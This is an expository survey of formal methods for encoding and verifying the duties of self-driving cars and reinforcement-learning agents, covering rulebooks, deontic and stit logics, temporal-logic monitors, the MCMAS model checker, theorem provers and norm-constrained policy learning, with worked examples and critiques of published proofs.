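In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method used on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly a possible course of events violates the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rule on speed limits might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so a car that has already broken the rule can still limit the violation by slowing down. The rulebook also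 ranks some or all of the rules. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

Here are the three options, with 1 for a violation:

| | Wait behind | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It comes too close to the cyclist | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It crosses the line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

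Censi and colleagues discuss a similar case with an ordinary obstacle. They put "don't get blocked" at the top and leave the rules about crossing the line and keeping distance unranked relative to each other. Squeezing past and crossing the line are then both better than waiting, and developers may choose between them. Ranking the line rule above the distance rule makes the car squeeze past.

That may be acceptable for a parked van, but it is dangerous for a cyclist. It is better to rank keeping a distance from the cyclist first, not getting blocked second, and not crossing the line third. The car then crosses the line, but a rule against collisions, ranked above all three, makes it wait while there is oncoming traffic.

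Now suppose the cyclist falls in front of the car, which has no time to stop and could swerve only into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues propose ranking the rule against collisions that are the car's fault above the rule against collisions that others cause. If the cyclist alone was at fault for the fall, and the car would be to blame for hitting the oncoming vehicle, the car hits the cyclist. The severity of the injuries doesn't change this, because the higher-ranked rule always takes priority.

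Censi and colleagues write that their example fully captures RSS. That claim is too strong, because their ranking of rules includes neither RSS's safe distances nor its proper response. They also describe a rule that measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A designer who ranked this rule highest would get a car that looks for the least harmful collision.

The "Deontic Machine" of Kulicki and Trypuz (2019), in *Judging Actions on the Basis of Prima Facie Duties*, combines two ideas. One is W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. The other is a logic in which each action has a value such as "obligatory", "neutral" or "forbidden". Glavaničová and Pascucci (2020), in *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts*, explain three systems of this kind that Kulicki and Trypuz published in 2016. They differ in what happens when one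 norm requires an action and another forbids it:

- On the pessimistic view, the action is forbidden.
- On the optimistic view, it is obligatory.
- On the neutral view, it is neither purely obligatory nor purely forbidden, and so counts as neutral.

When the cyclist falls and the opposite lane is empty, the duty not to hit people requires the car to cross the line and forbids it to stay in its lane, while the rule about lines does the reverse. Both options therefore have the same status under each view, and none of the views helps the car choose until someone adds weights.

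Glavaničová and Pascucci also object that the neutral view makes a real conflict look like a choice that doesn't matter, so nobody has a reason to improve the rules. Their own system resolves a conflict between two sources of norms only if one source outranks the other, and otherwise records it as unresolved. If the duty to protect people comes from a higher source than the traffic code, the car ought to cross the line. If both norms come from the same code, the conflict remains until someone revises the code or adds a priority rule.

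In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright draws on Kant to argue that a logic of law should expose conflicts instead of working around them, so that people can resolve them. This is good advice for the people who write and encode the rules. But a car on the road still has to act, so it needs a ranking of the rules to settle any conflict those people missed.

In temporal-logic monitoring, the car's planner chooses what to do and a monitor checks the result. Signal temporal logic extends linear temporal logic (LTL) with time limits and measured quantities such as speed. It has been used to encode and monitor RSS since 2019, according to the references in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026). A formula for the rear car might require it to brake by at least b_min whenever the situation has been dangerous for longer than ρ seconds.

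A monitor can also measure how well a car complies. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists this among the advantages of temporal logic. In the earlier example with a safe gap of 56.5 metres, a car whose gap shrinks to 50 metres falls 6.5 metres short.

An RSS monitor would not detect the conflict over the cyclist, because the RSS rules do not mention road markings. It would check only whether the car keeps safe distances from the cyclist and oncoming traffic. A monitor for the traffic code would report that the car crossed the line, perhaps by 80 centimetres, unless the engineer had written an exception into the formula. It might also report that a car squeezing past came 80 centimetres too close to the cyclist. The monitor would give both violations the same number and could not rank them, although one is more serious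 than the other.

A rulebook is the most practical of these methods for a car that has to act, because any finite set of options includes at least one that no other option beats. Monitors are better for collecting evidence about how the car drives, including how often it breaks low-ranked rules.

### Translating traffic law with language models

Encoding laws by hand is error-prone, as Bhuiyan and colleagues' mistakes show, and every country has its own traffic code, so researchers have begun to use language models. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to translate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits. Both models are several generations old, so their performance is a poor guide to what current models can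 do.

According to *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), language models still often produce logic with faulty syntax or missing conditions unless people simplify the text first. The paper presents a prompt that guides a model through four stages to translate a traffic rule into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) also use Prolog, along with Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute. Logical English should make an encoding easier for lawyers to check.

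Syntax errors are the lesser problem, because a program rejects them at once. The encoding of rule 140 is syntactically valid but means the opposite of what was intended. The review also describes systems that skip the translation and have a language model revise each planned action based on the relevant rules. This avoids errors in the formulas, but leaves no formula to check the car against.

Automatic checks can catch some errors of meaning. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues formalised part of the German road traffic act, including the rule that drivers must generally keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead. Because "generally" is vague, they wrote two versions of when the rule applies. The broad version covers all vehicles not in a convoy. The narrow version covers only vehicles to which the rule certainly applies, which are those not in a convoy and driving faster than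 10 metres per second.

Every case in the narrow version must also belong to the broad one. If an encoder forgets to exclude convoys from the narrow version, a solver can find a counterexample, such as a convoy vehicle driving faster than 10 metres per second, so the encoder knows where to look. The same check would work on formulas from a language model. The check cannot detect a mistake that appears in both versions, such as a definition of "vehicle" that leaves out trams.

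## Checking a controller against its obligations

An engineer who has a correct formula for a traffic rule still has to check a particular car against it. If the formula expresses a duty, the engineer needs to know both whether the car has that duty and whether the car fulfills it.

In Horty's logic, a car's duties follow from the values of its possible histories, so badly chosen values give it the wrong duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore have a system designer make sure that the car has the right duties before a control engineer builds a controller that meets them. In the merging example, if a successful merge is worth 6, car A ought to see to it that there is no collision. A controller that merges whenever it predicts that B will slow violates this duty. If a successful merge is worth 10, A has no such duty, but a controller that always yields still prevents the collision.

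An engineer can check whether a controller meets a known duty by using ordinary model checking to test whether its action guarantees the required result. A controller that always takes an optimal action meets all its duties. Finding out which duties it has is harder, because they depend on the values of infinitely many histories. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas developed an algorithm to find them, which they extended and implemented in 2021.

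### Stit automata

The algorithm works on a stit automaton, a finite description from which a program can generate the whole tree of histories. Its main parts are:

- A finite set of states, one of them initial, with a record of which basic statements are true in each.
- The actions available in each state, and the transitions they can cause. One action may lead to several next states, but two different actions never lead from a state to the same next state.
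- A weight for each transition, which is a number.
- An accumulation function, which turns the endless sequence of weights along a run into a single value.

Each run of the automaton becomes a history, and the run's accumulated value becomes the value of that history. The accumulation function might take the long-run average of the weights, the smallest weight, or a discounted sum, in which later weights count for less.

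The way weights are combined into a history's value can affect duties unexpectedly. Suppose each weight is the time to collision in seconds, and a history's value is the smallest weight that occurs on it. If a car came within half a second of a crash an hour ago, none of its possible histories can be worth more than 0.5. If nothing worse can happen now, they are all worth the same, so no action is better than another and the car ought to ensure only what is inevitable. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that discounted sums and long-run averages avoid this problem, because they rank possible futures the same way whatever happened before.

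### Finding a car's duties

To decide whether a car in the initial state ought to see to it that p, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. For each action available now, build a version of the automaton in which every run starts with that action and is otherwise unrestricted.
2. Compute the best and worst values of the runs in each version.
3. Discard an action if its best value is lower than the worst value of some other action.
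4. Use ordinary model checking to test whether p holds on every run of each remaining version. If so, the car has the duty.

With the first set of values for the merging example, yielding is worth 7 to 8 and merging is worth 0 to 6. The algorithm discards merging because 6 is less than 7. Yielding guarantees no collision, so A has a duty to ensure that there is none. If the duty is to ensure p deliberately, the algorithm also checks that p is false on at least one run of the original automaton.

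The method for step 2 depends on the accumulation function. For discounted sums, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas convert the automaton into a Markov decision process (a model of states, actions, chance transitions and rewards) and solve it by value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of each state's value. Running value iteration with the sign of every weight reversed gives the worst value.

The running time is O(2σ(|T| + c + |T|·2^|p|)), where σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, |T| is the number of states and transitions, c is the cost of finding the best and worst values, and |p| is the length of the formula. Large automata are therefore manageable if the formula is short and these values are easy to compute.

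Horty's definition compares all the histories that an action leaves open, so the worst value of an action includes the car's own later mistakes. If a car yields now but could still drive into a wall tomorrow, the crash counts toward the worst value of yielding. An engineer who wants useful duties may therefore need to exclude later actions that the controller would never take.

For a conditional duty, the algorithm compares only runs that satisfy the condition. It finds them by following the runs for a fixed number of steps, τ, so the condition must be settled within that limit, as in "car B slows within three steps". The number of runs can grow like σ^τ, where σ is the number of transitions from each state. With four transitions, ten steps give about a million runs.

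### When the algorithm misses a duty

Step 3 compares the whole range of values for each action, whereas Horty's definition compares actions separately for each choice the other agents might make. Suppose the values are:

| | Car B keeps its speed | Car B slows |
|---|---|---|
| Car A yields | 8 | 4 |
| Car A merges | 5 | 3 |

Yielding is better whatever B does, so by the definition it strictly dominates merging, and A ought to yield. But the algorithm compares only the ranges of values, which are 4 to 8 for yielding and 3 to 5 for merging. These ranges overlap, so it keeps both actions and finds no duty to yield. The ranges alone cannot determine whether A ought to yield, because if we swap the two values for merging, the ranges stay the same but neither action dominates, and "no duty" becomes the right answer.

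The error comes from a step in the correctness proof that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published in 2020. That step equates dominance with a comparison of whole ranges and leaves out the other agents' choices. The two are equivalent, apart from ties, if the car is the only agent in the model and other drivers' behavior counts as a chance outcome of the car's actions. But this assumption changes the model so that A no longer has a duty to yield, even by the definition.

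Ties cause a smaller discrepancy. If yielding is worth 7 to 8 and merging 0 to 7, yielding strictly dominates merging, but the algorithm does not rule out merging because merging's best value is not below yielding's worst.

The algorithm errs only by keeping actions that it should discard. It discards merging only if the worst result of yielding beats the best result of merging, and in that case yielding is better whatever B does. Any duty it reports is therefore genuine, but it may miss duties and so report permissions that the car does not have. In the table, it would wrongly permit A to merge. An engineer could fix this by computing a separate range for each combination of the other agents' present choices and comparing actions within each combination, but this would take many more calculations.

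### A highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their program on a controller that Alain Girault designed for entering, driving along and leaving an automated highway. Girault had shown that if every car uses the controller, no collisions occur, and each car either completes its journey or safely gives up trying to enter. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turned the controller into a stit automaton that also allows for reckless drivers who don't use it. The car can therefore collide from almost any state except "do not enter", where it has given up trying to enter.

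The first check covers three missions, which are ordinary temporal formulas: the car can eventually get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and there is at least one future in which it never collides. The automaton satisfies all three, but they are weak requirements because each holds if a single suitable future exists.

The duty never to collide, O[A cstit: □¬collision], fails in every state except "do not enter", because the car alone cannot rule out a crash. The duty to avoid a collision at just the next step fails in the same states, and so does even the conditional duty to ensure that there is never a collision, given that there never is one. The condition limits which histories the algorithm compares, but the best actions must still guarantee safety on all their histories, and none of them does.

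Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then modified the automaton to include a second car, which appears only through the possible outcomes of the first car's actions. The second car now normally avoids the first, so a collision is possible only if the first car refuses to yield at the entry and the second drives aggressively. The three missions still hold. The results at the entry depend on the weights:

| | Only yielding is optimal | Refusing to yield is optimal |
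|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid a collision at the next step | yes | no |
| Permission not to deliberately wait for the right of way | no | yes |
| Permission to deliberately go without waiting for it | no | yes |

No weights could give this car both the duty to avoid a collision at the next step and permission to drive aggressively. Its only aggressive action is refusing to yield, which may cause a crash. The permission holds only if that action is optimal, in which case the duty fails. To have both, an engineer would need to add an assertive manoeuvre that cannot cause a collision at the next step.

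The weights can also remove a useful permission. Suppose the car is an ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the highway early. In the original automaton, it has permission to do so from any state where it can reach the exit in time. If the weights in the modified automaton make courteous cruising the only optimal action, the ambulance stays on the highway for at least one more step and may lose this permission.

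The duty never to collide still fails at the start of the modified automaton, but for a different reason. Although the car could now avoid every collision by always yielding, its present choice cannot guarantee that it will. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention as possibly more suitable for the missions, is the better choice for checking whether the car can stay safe. The duty to avoid a collision at the next step is more useful for working out what the car ought to do now.

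The study shows that the method works on a small controller, but it does not show that the controller meets its duties. The new duty to avoid a collision at the next step also depends on the assumption that the second car is usually careful. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the weights by hand and suggest that future programs could adjust them to produce the desired duties.

### What an agent knows if others work correctly

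Another approach starts from rules the designer has already chosen. In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states in an interpreted system into green (correct) states and red (faulty) ones. A red state might represent a crashed program or a breach of a communication protocol.

The formula O_i p is true if p is true in every global state where agent i is in a green state. It means "p holds whenever agent i functions correctly", not "i ought to ensure p", despite the symbol O. O_i p does not imply p, because agent i may be in a red state now.

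Since the designer decides which states are correct, nobody has to compute the agent's duties. A model checker can test whether the agent meets them by checking that it never enters a red state. Lomuscio and Sergot are more interested in which properties of the system still hold when an agent malfunctions, so they define a new kind of knowledge, written here as K_i^j p, meaning that agent i knows p assuming that agent j functions correctly. This formula is true if p holds in every global state where i has its present local state and j is in a green one.

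Schwammberger's crossing controller relies on this kind of knowledge. When every other car it has asked answers "yes", its knowledge that they are keeping out of its path depends on the assumption that they answer correctly. K_i^j p does not imply p, because agent j may be faulty. If i can already tell from its local state that j is faulty, no global state satisfies the definition's condition, so K_i^j p is true for every p, including contradictions. Before relying on such knowledge, a controller should therefore check that it does not already know the other agent is faulty.

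Lomuscio and Sergot apply the logic to the bit-transmission problem. A sender must send one bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until it gets the bit, and then sends acknowledgements forever. Once an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, because the receiver would not otherwise have sent one.

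Now suppose the receiver may malfunction. Lomuscio and Sergot, in *The bit transmission problem revisited*, work through three variations, and the results differ with the fault:

| Possible fault | What the sender knows when an acknowledgement arrives |
|---|---|
| The receiver gets the bit but may not acknowledge it | The receiver knows the bit |
| The receiver may send an acknowledgement before it gets the bit | The receiver knows the bit, if the receiver functions correctly |
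| The same, but a third agent blocks false acknowledgements | The receiver knows the bit, if the third agent functions correctly |

The first fault may delay the sender but cannot give it a false belief. Under the second, the sender loses its ordinary knowledge that the receiver has the bit, because an acknowledgement might now come from a receiver without it. With the third agent added, the sender has to trust that agent instead of the receiver. This is worthwhile if the new agent is simpler or easier to verify, as a small monitor usually is compared with the planner it supervises.

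### The MCMAS model checker

Doing such calculations by hand is tedious even for two agents. Raimondi and Lomuscio automated them in *Automatic verification of multi-agent systems by model checking* and tested their program on the bit-transmission problem with faults. This work led to MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems. Users describe each agent by its variables, its available actions, a protocol that determines which actions it may take in each local state, and rules for how its state changes.

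*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) uses the fault-free version of the bit-transmission problem as an introductory example. The sender has four local states, one for each combination of the bit's value and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver has three: no bit, 0 and 1. The MCMAS model checker verifies that after an acknowledgement the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, and that the bit's value is not common knowledge, as expected from the theorem about unreliable messages.

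MCMAS avoids listing states one by one. It stores sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that merge repeated parts of a table of truth values. In one small example, this reduces a tree of 15 nodes to a graph of five. The savings depend on how regular the system is, as the times for four puzzles show:

| Puzzle | Size | Binary variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner, without revealing who | 250 cryptographers | 2,253 | 51 minutes |
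| Children work out whether their own foreheads are muddy | 120 children | 615 | 13 minutes |
| Prisoners communicate only by switching a light on or off | 25 prisoners | 196 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| A card game | 14 cards | 129 | 4 hours 56 minutes |

The number of variables is a poor guide to how long a check will take. The card game has the fewest variables but took the longest, and MCMAS could not finish checking the 16-card version within a day.

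The time given for the cryptographers was for checking a purely temporal property. Lomuscio and colleagues also checked whether the protocol hides the payer's identity, which requires the knowledge operator. MCMAS took 14 seconds for 60 cryptographers. Another model checker, MCK, took 13 hours for 20 and could not finish 30 within a day. The developers of MCMAS ran these tests themselves, on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. They expect NuSMV, an established temporal model checker, to be faster than MCMAS on some other models.

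The 2015 description omits the operator for correct functioning, and none of these times measures it. An earlier description by Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi includes the operator and gives a formula meaning that, as long as player 1 functions correctly, players 1 and 2 can together force a win at any step. They report that checking time, knowledge and correct functioning together is PSPACE-complete for compact descriptions of a system, the same as for a basic branching-time logic. Adding strategies makes the problem EXPTIME-complete. Imperial College London lists correct behaviour among the properties that MCMAS can check.

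An engineer who uses MCMAS to check what a robot can guarantee should select the tool's option for uniform strategies. Otherwise, MCMAS may report that the robot can guarantee an outcome it could achieve only by guessing.

A basic MCMAS model also has a fixed number of agents, which makes traffic awkward to model. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental versions of MCMAS for any number of agents and for open systems.

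### Checks while a robot is running

*Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (Qu and Veres, 2018) uses MCMAS to check a robot's planned actions against its rules. The robot lists its possible actions, predicts their consequences, and looks for conflicts with its beliefs and rules. In a safety-critical situation, it must reject any action that would break a rule under at least one combination of truth values for its uncertain perceptions. Twenty uncertain perceptions have about a million combinations, but a decision diagram can represent them together.

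When the check finds a conflict, it produces a counterexample that the robot can use to decide which sensor readings to gather next. Qu and Veres leave resolving conflicts to other methods. Their check can stop a robot from breaking its rules, but only if the predicted consequences include what actually happens.

### Proving what a set of rules implies

Model checking requires a particular system, but a designer who wants to know what a set of rules implies for every system that follows them can use a theorem prover. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for developing such rules with existing provers, chiefly Isabelle/HOL.

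Isabelle/HOL uses classical higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things. LogiKEy defines the operators of other logics within it. A statement p becomes a function that returns true or false for each world, and □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it. Users can then prove statements about obligations in Isabelle/HOL without writing a new prover for deontic logic.

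The work has three layers: the logic, the ethical or legal theory written in it, and examples to test the theory. If an example gives an unacceptable result, the designer can change the theory or the logic. For example, a prover can derive a contradiction from the obvious translation of the four sentences about yielding and signalling into standard deontic logic (SDL). The designer can then replace SDL with a logic of conditional obligation, such as Lennart Åqvist's system E, and use a model finder to look for a situation in which all four sentences are true.

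MCMAS and the algorithm for stit automata do not allow this kind of experiment, because their operators have fixed meanings. A theorem prover can also establish results about any number of cars without listing their states. But a proof that the rules require cars to yield does not show that any particular controller yields. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas expect theorem proving and model checking to complement each other in deployed systems.

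The drawback of this flexibility is that higher-order logic is undecidable, so a prover may search forever. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that many modal formulas translate into a decidable part of the logic, and that undecidability often did not hinder their case studies, which include an application of European data protection law and a formalisation of the philosopher Alan Gewirth's moral theory.

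Benzmüller and colleagues also propose that a machine use an "ethical reasoner" to assess the actions its planner suggests before carrying them out. This seems practical for a smart home that can wait for an answer before sharing personal data. A car about to merge would need an answer within a fraction of a second, so it should treat a missing answer as a refusal and have a safe action ready.

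## Obligations for agents trained by reinforcement learning

Girault designed the highway controller by hand. Many newer controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Nobody writes rules for such an agent, but its rewards rank its possible futures, and Horty's logic can derive obligations from such a ranking.

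### From rewards to histories

The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state s and picks an action. Chance then selects the next state, with probabilities that depend only on s and the action, and the agent receives a reward. A policy π fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of taking each one. Its value from state s is the expected sum of rewards

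V_π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + ...], with s₀ = s

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, unroll an MDP into a stit model:

- Each visit to a state becomes a moment, so a state that the agent visits five times on one history appears there five times.
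- Each action becomes a choice.
- The value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards.

The quality of a choice K at moment m is then Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) · max Q(K′), where the sum is over the moments m′ that K may lead to and the maximum is over the choices K′ available at each m′. This matches the calculation of the best action in the MDP, so the best choices in the tree are exactly the optimal actions.

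The tree has only one agent. The model treats other drivers' actions as chance events, so it cannot express what another driver could have prevented.

### Duties of an action and duties of a policy

In the resulting logic, Expected Act Utilitarian logic (EAU), O[i cstit: p] expresses an expected ought. The statement p may be about probability. For example, P≥0.75[□¬playground] means that a drone has at least a 75% chance of never flying over the playground. In gusty weather, the drone may have no action that guarantees it will avoid the playground, so it could not fulfil a duty to avoid it with certainty.

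This ought covers only the present action, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add a strategic ought, O[i s-stit: p], which is true if every optimal policy guarantees p when the agent follows it from now on.

Suppose a drone can enter a valley or fly around it, and flying around is worth 7.5. Once inside, it can land at a clinic, worth 10, or circle, worth 6.8. The optimal policy is to enter and land, so the drone has a strategic duty to land at the clinic. It has no such duty under the basic ought, because entering the valley leaves circling open. The strategic ought suits agents that reliably follow their policy, because a drone that is going to circle after entering the valley would do better to fly around it.

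The program that checks strategic duties works in three steps:

1. Find an optimal policy by value iteration.
2. Delete every action that the policy does not take. This leaves a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance alone.
3. Use Storm, an existing probabilistic model checker, to test whether the chain satisfies the formula.

If several policies are optimal, the program checks only one. It can therefore report a duty that the agent does not have, because another optimal policy may violate the formula. The algorithm for stit automata makes the opposite error and misses duties that the agent does have.

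Shea-Blymyer and Abbas timed the program on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and over three million transitions. They list times for seven of the 20 formulas they checked. Deciding whether the agent had a strategic duty took 21 to 25 seconds on a laptop processor. Deciding whether any policy ensured the formula took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because the program had to search the whole model instead of a chain with fewer than 200,000 transitions.

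### A drone, a hospital and a playground

The main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. It moves up, down, left or right on a small grid. A move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in one of the other directions. The drone gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point at every other space, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 75%, although the detour is almost twice as long. The highest probability of avoiding it that any policy can achieve is 99.8%.

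Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave the rewards alone and adjust the policy. It consists of 64 numbers, the probabilities of taking each of four actions in each of 16 states. One gradient shows which small changes to these numbers would most increase the chance of avoiding the playground, and another shows which would most increase the expected reward. They compared three methods:

- Line search mixes the safest policy with the reward-optimal one in 100 steps and picks the best mixture that meets the threshold.
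- The average-gradient method follows the average of the two gradients.
- The alternating-gradient method follows the safety gradient while the probability is below 75% and the reward gradient while it is above.

| | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-optimal policy | near 0 | 142 |
| Line search | near 100% | about 110 |
| Average gradient | near 100% | just under 110 |
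| Alternating gradient | about 75% | almost 120 |

The alternating method earns almost 10% more reward than the other two, but only by raising the drone's risk to the permitted limit whenever the drone is safer than required. The drone crosses the playground on about one trip in four, although a policy that almost never does so would have earned only slightly less. Anyone using this method should therefore set the threshold at a risk that people will really accept. The designer should also check the final policy again, because the probability moves above and below the threshold during the search.

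The same program can check fallback duties. When a checkpoint has a high reward, the drone ought to reach it at the next step with a probability of at least 70%. If the wind pushes the drone north instead, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 60%, so that it can try again.

A rule with a condition caused more trouble. The drone may cross the playground if it visits the checkpoint, where its cargo is checked for safety. The formula, P≥0.75[◇playground] → P>0.9[◇checkpoint], compares two probabilities without linking the events, so a drone that crosses the playground before visiting the checkpoint also satisfies it. The best policy that went through the checkpoint earned less than 40. These policies have no memory, so the drone must act the same way at a given place before and after the safety check.

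In a further test, the agent did not know the rewards in advance. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas generated 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells and required the agent to have a more than 75% chance of staying out of "coin" cells, which carried rewards. While the agent explored, a shield blocked any action that would break this rule. An agent that followed only the reward gradient never learned the rule, and without the shield its average chance of obeying would have been below 20%. The alternating method raised the average, but it levelled out below the required 75%. On these figures, the average agent still needs the shield, although Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a designer could remove it at that point to save computing time.

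### Improving a policy without breaking the rule

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the policy that earns the most among those that satisfy a probabilistic constraint, such as "reach the goal without entering the hazard, with probability at least λ". Their algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and visits the states one by one. At state s it does the following:

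1. Compute x(s′) for every state s′, the probability of success from there under the current policy.
2. For each action a, compute Y(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · x(s′), where T is the transition probability. This is the chance of success if the agent takes a now and follows the current policy afterwards.
3. Keep the actions for which Y(s, a) is at least λ.
4. Switch to the kept action with the highest expected reward, if it is better than the current one.

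Makarova and Abbas offer a proof that this process ends at a local optimum, a policy that no change at a single state can improve without breaking the constraint. Every switch increases the value and there are finitely many policies, so the process must stop. They add that every policy along the way satisfies the constraint, because step 3 allows only actions that preserve it.

That last claim is false. The constraint applies to the starting state, but step 3 checks the state where the action changes. Suppose a robot must reach its charger with a probability of at least 0.5. It first has to pass a sticking door, where it gets stuck for good half the time. Beyond the door it takes a corridor that always leads to the charger, so its overall chance is 0.5. Another corridor brings more reward but leads to the charger only half the time, which is just enough to pass the check beyond the door.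 Switching to it lowers the robot's chance from the start to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so this one change breaks the constraint, and several changes along the same route multiply the loss.

The test can also be too strict. A state that the robot rarely visits may have no action that reaches λ, even though the policy as a whole satisfies the constraint. The algorithm could avoid both problems by recomputing the probability from the starting state before it accepts a change. This would require solving one more system of linear equations for each candidate action.

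Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small MDPs:

| MDP | Constraint | Best possible value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states | reach state 3, at least 40% | 71.05 | found the best policy |
| 4 states | reach state 2 before state 3, at least 56% | 69.98 | found the best policy |
| 6 states | reach state 2, at least 30% | 78.71 | stuck at 26.03 |
| 6 states | reach a goal without entering the hazard, at least 85% | 168.42 | stuck at a local optimum |

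Random exploration can free the algorithm from a local optimum. With probability ε, the algorithm picks one of the kept actions at random, even if this lowers the value. On the last task, only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy at the best setting, ε = 0.4. The runs took less than 0.2 seconds, but with so few states a computer can try every policy, which is how Makarova and Abbas obtained the best possible values. They report no broken constraints, so the error in the proof did not show up in these tests.

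### Which comes first, the duty or the value?

Both repair methods impose a rule on an agent whose rewards lead it to break that rule. This is hard to reconcile with EAU's definition of duty. The drone's strategic duties follow from its optimal policy, which almost always crosses the playground, so the drone has no strategic duty to avoid the playground. If the optimal policy is unique, the drone even has a duty to cross the playground with high probability. Repairing the policy does not change these duties, because the rewards stay the same.

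Makarova and Abbas distinguish two rewards. An explicit reward encodes the agent's mission, such as helping an elderly person through the morning quickly. An implicit reward, which nobody writes down, encodes the norms, for example that breakfast follows the shower on most days. The agent meets its obligations if it acts optimally under the implicit reward.

Such a reward may not exist in the usual form. For some requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), no reward that depends only on single steps makes every optimal policy satisfy the requirement, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of probabilistic formulas. Designers would then have to assign values to whole histories. They would need a criterion for deciding which histories deserve high values, and the obvious criterion is the rule they wanted to derive. Makarova and Abbas concede that this circularity seems to make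 a separate scale of moral value unnecessary, which conflicts with stit logic's premise that duties come from values.

Probability thresholds are even harder to handle. Suppose a history is worth 1 if the drone avoids the playground and 0 if it doesn't. The optimal policy avoids it 99.8% of the time, so a drone that avoids it only 75% of the time meets a 75% threshold but does not act optimally. Other values do not help if the drone may choose between policies at random. Suppose it follows this safe policy on four trips out of five and otherwise follows a reckless one that never avoids the playground. It still meets the threshold, but its expected value is a weighted average of the two policies' values, so it can be optimal only if both policies are. Therefore, no values can make every policy that meets the threshold optimal without making the reckless one optimal too.

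The circularity is harmless when an engineer wants to know what an existing reward implies. For example, it is useful to learn that the drone's reward gives it no duty to avoid the playground. When the engineer starts with a rule, it seems better to state the rule directly, as van Berkel and Lyon do by marking histories as ideal, and to use the reward only for the mission.

Designers can also use examples to teach a model a norm. *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes a model that learns a norm for pedestrian crossings from examples of drivers who obey it and from one rule written by an expert. About 81 of the 384 situations the model covers never occur in the examples, and the written rule helps the model evaluate them. The model needs at least one permitted move in every situation, just as standard deontic logic (SDL) requires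 at least one acceptable world.

### Supervisors that consult a theorem prover

The methods described so far require the MDP's transition probabilities. An agent that learns by trial and error does not have them, but a separate program can identify which actions break the rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a normative supervisor that translates the current state and the norms into defeasible deontic logic. The theorem prover SPINdle then derives which actions the norms forbid.

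The supervisor can act as a monitor and remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses. If every action is forbidden, it leaves only those that violate the norms least. During training, it can also penalise the agent for each forbidden action. The agent estimates future rewards and penalties separately, then either combines them in a weighted sum or minimises penalties first and uses rewards to choose among the remaining actions.

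Neufeld tested both uses on a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 extra points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The agents trained on 9,000 games, then played 1,000 more.

| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
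|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Monitor only | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The monitor alone prevents every violation, but the agent plays badly because it can no longer follow the habits it learned. An agent trained with penalties takes the ban into account when planning but still eats a ghost about once in seven games. Combining the monitor with penalty training gives the best play, and the only violation in 1,000 games occurred when Pac-Man ran into the ghost just as he ate the pellet.

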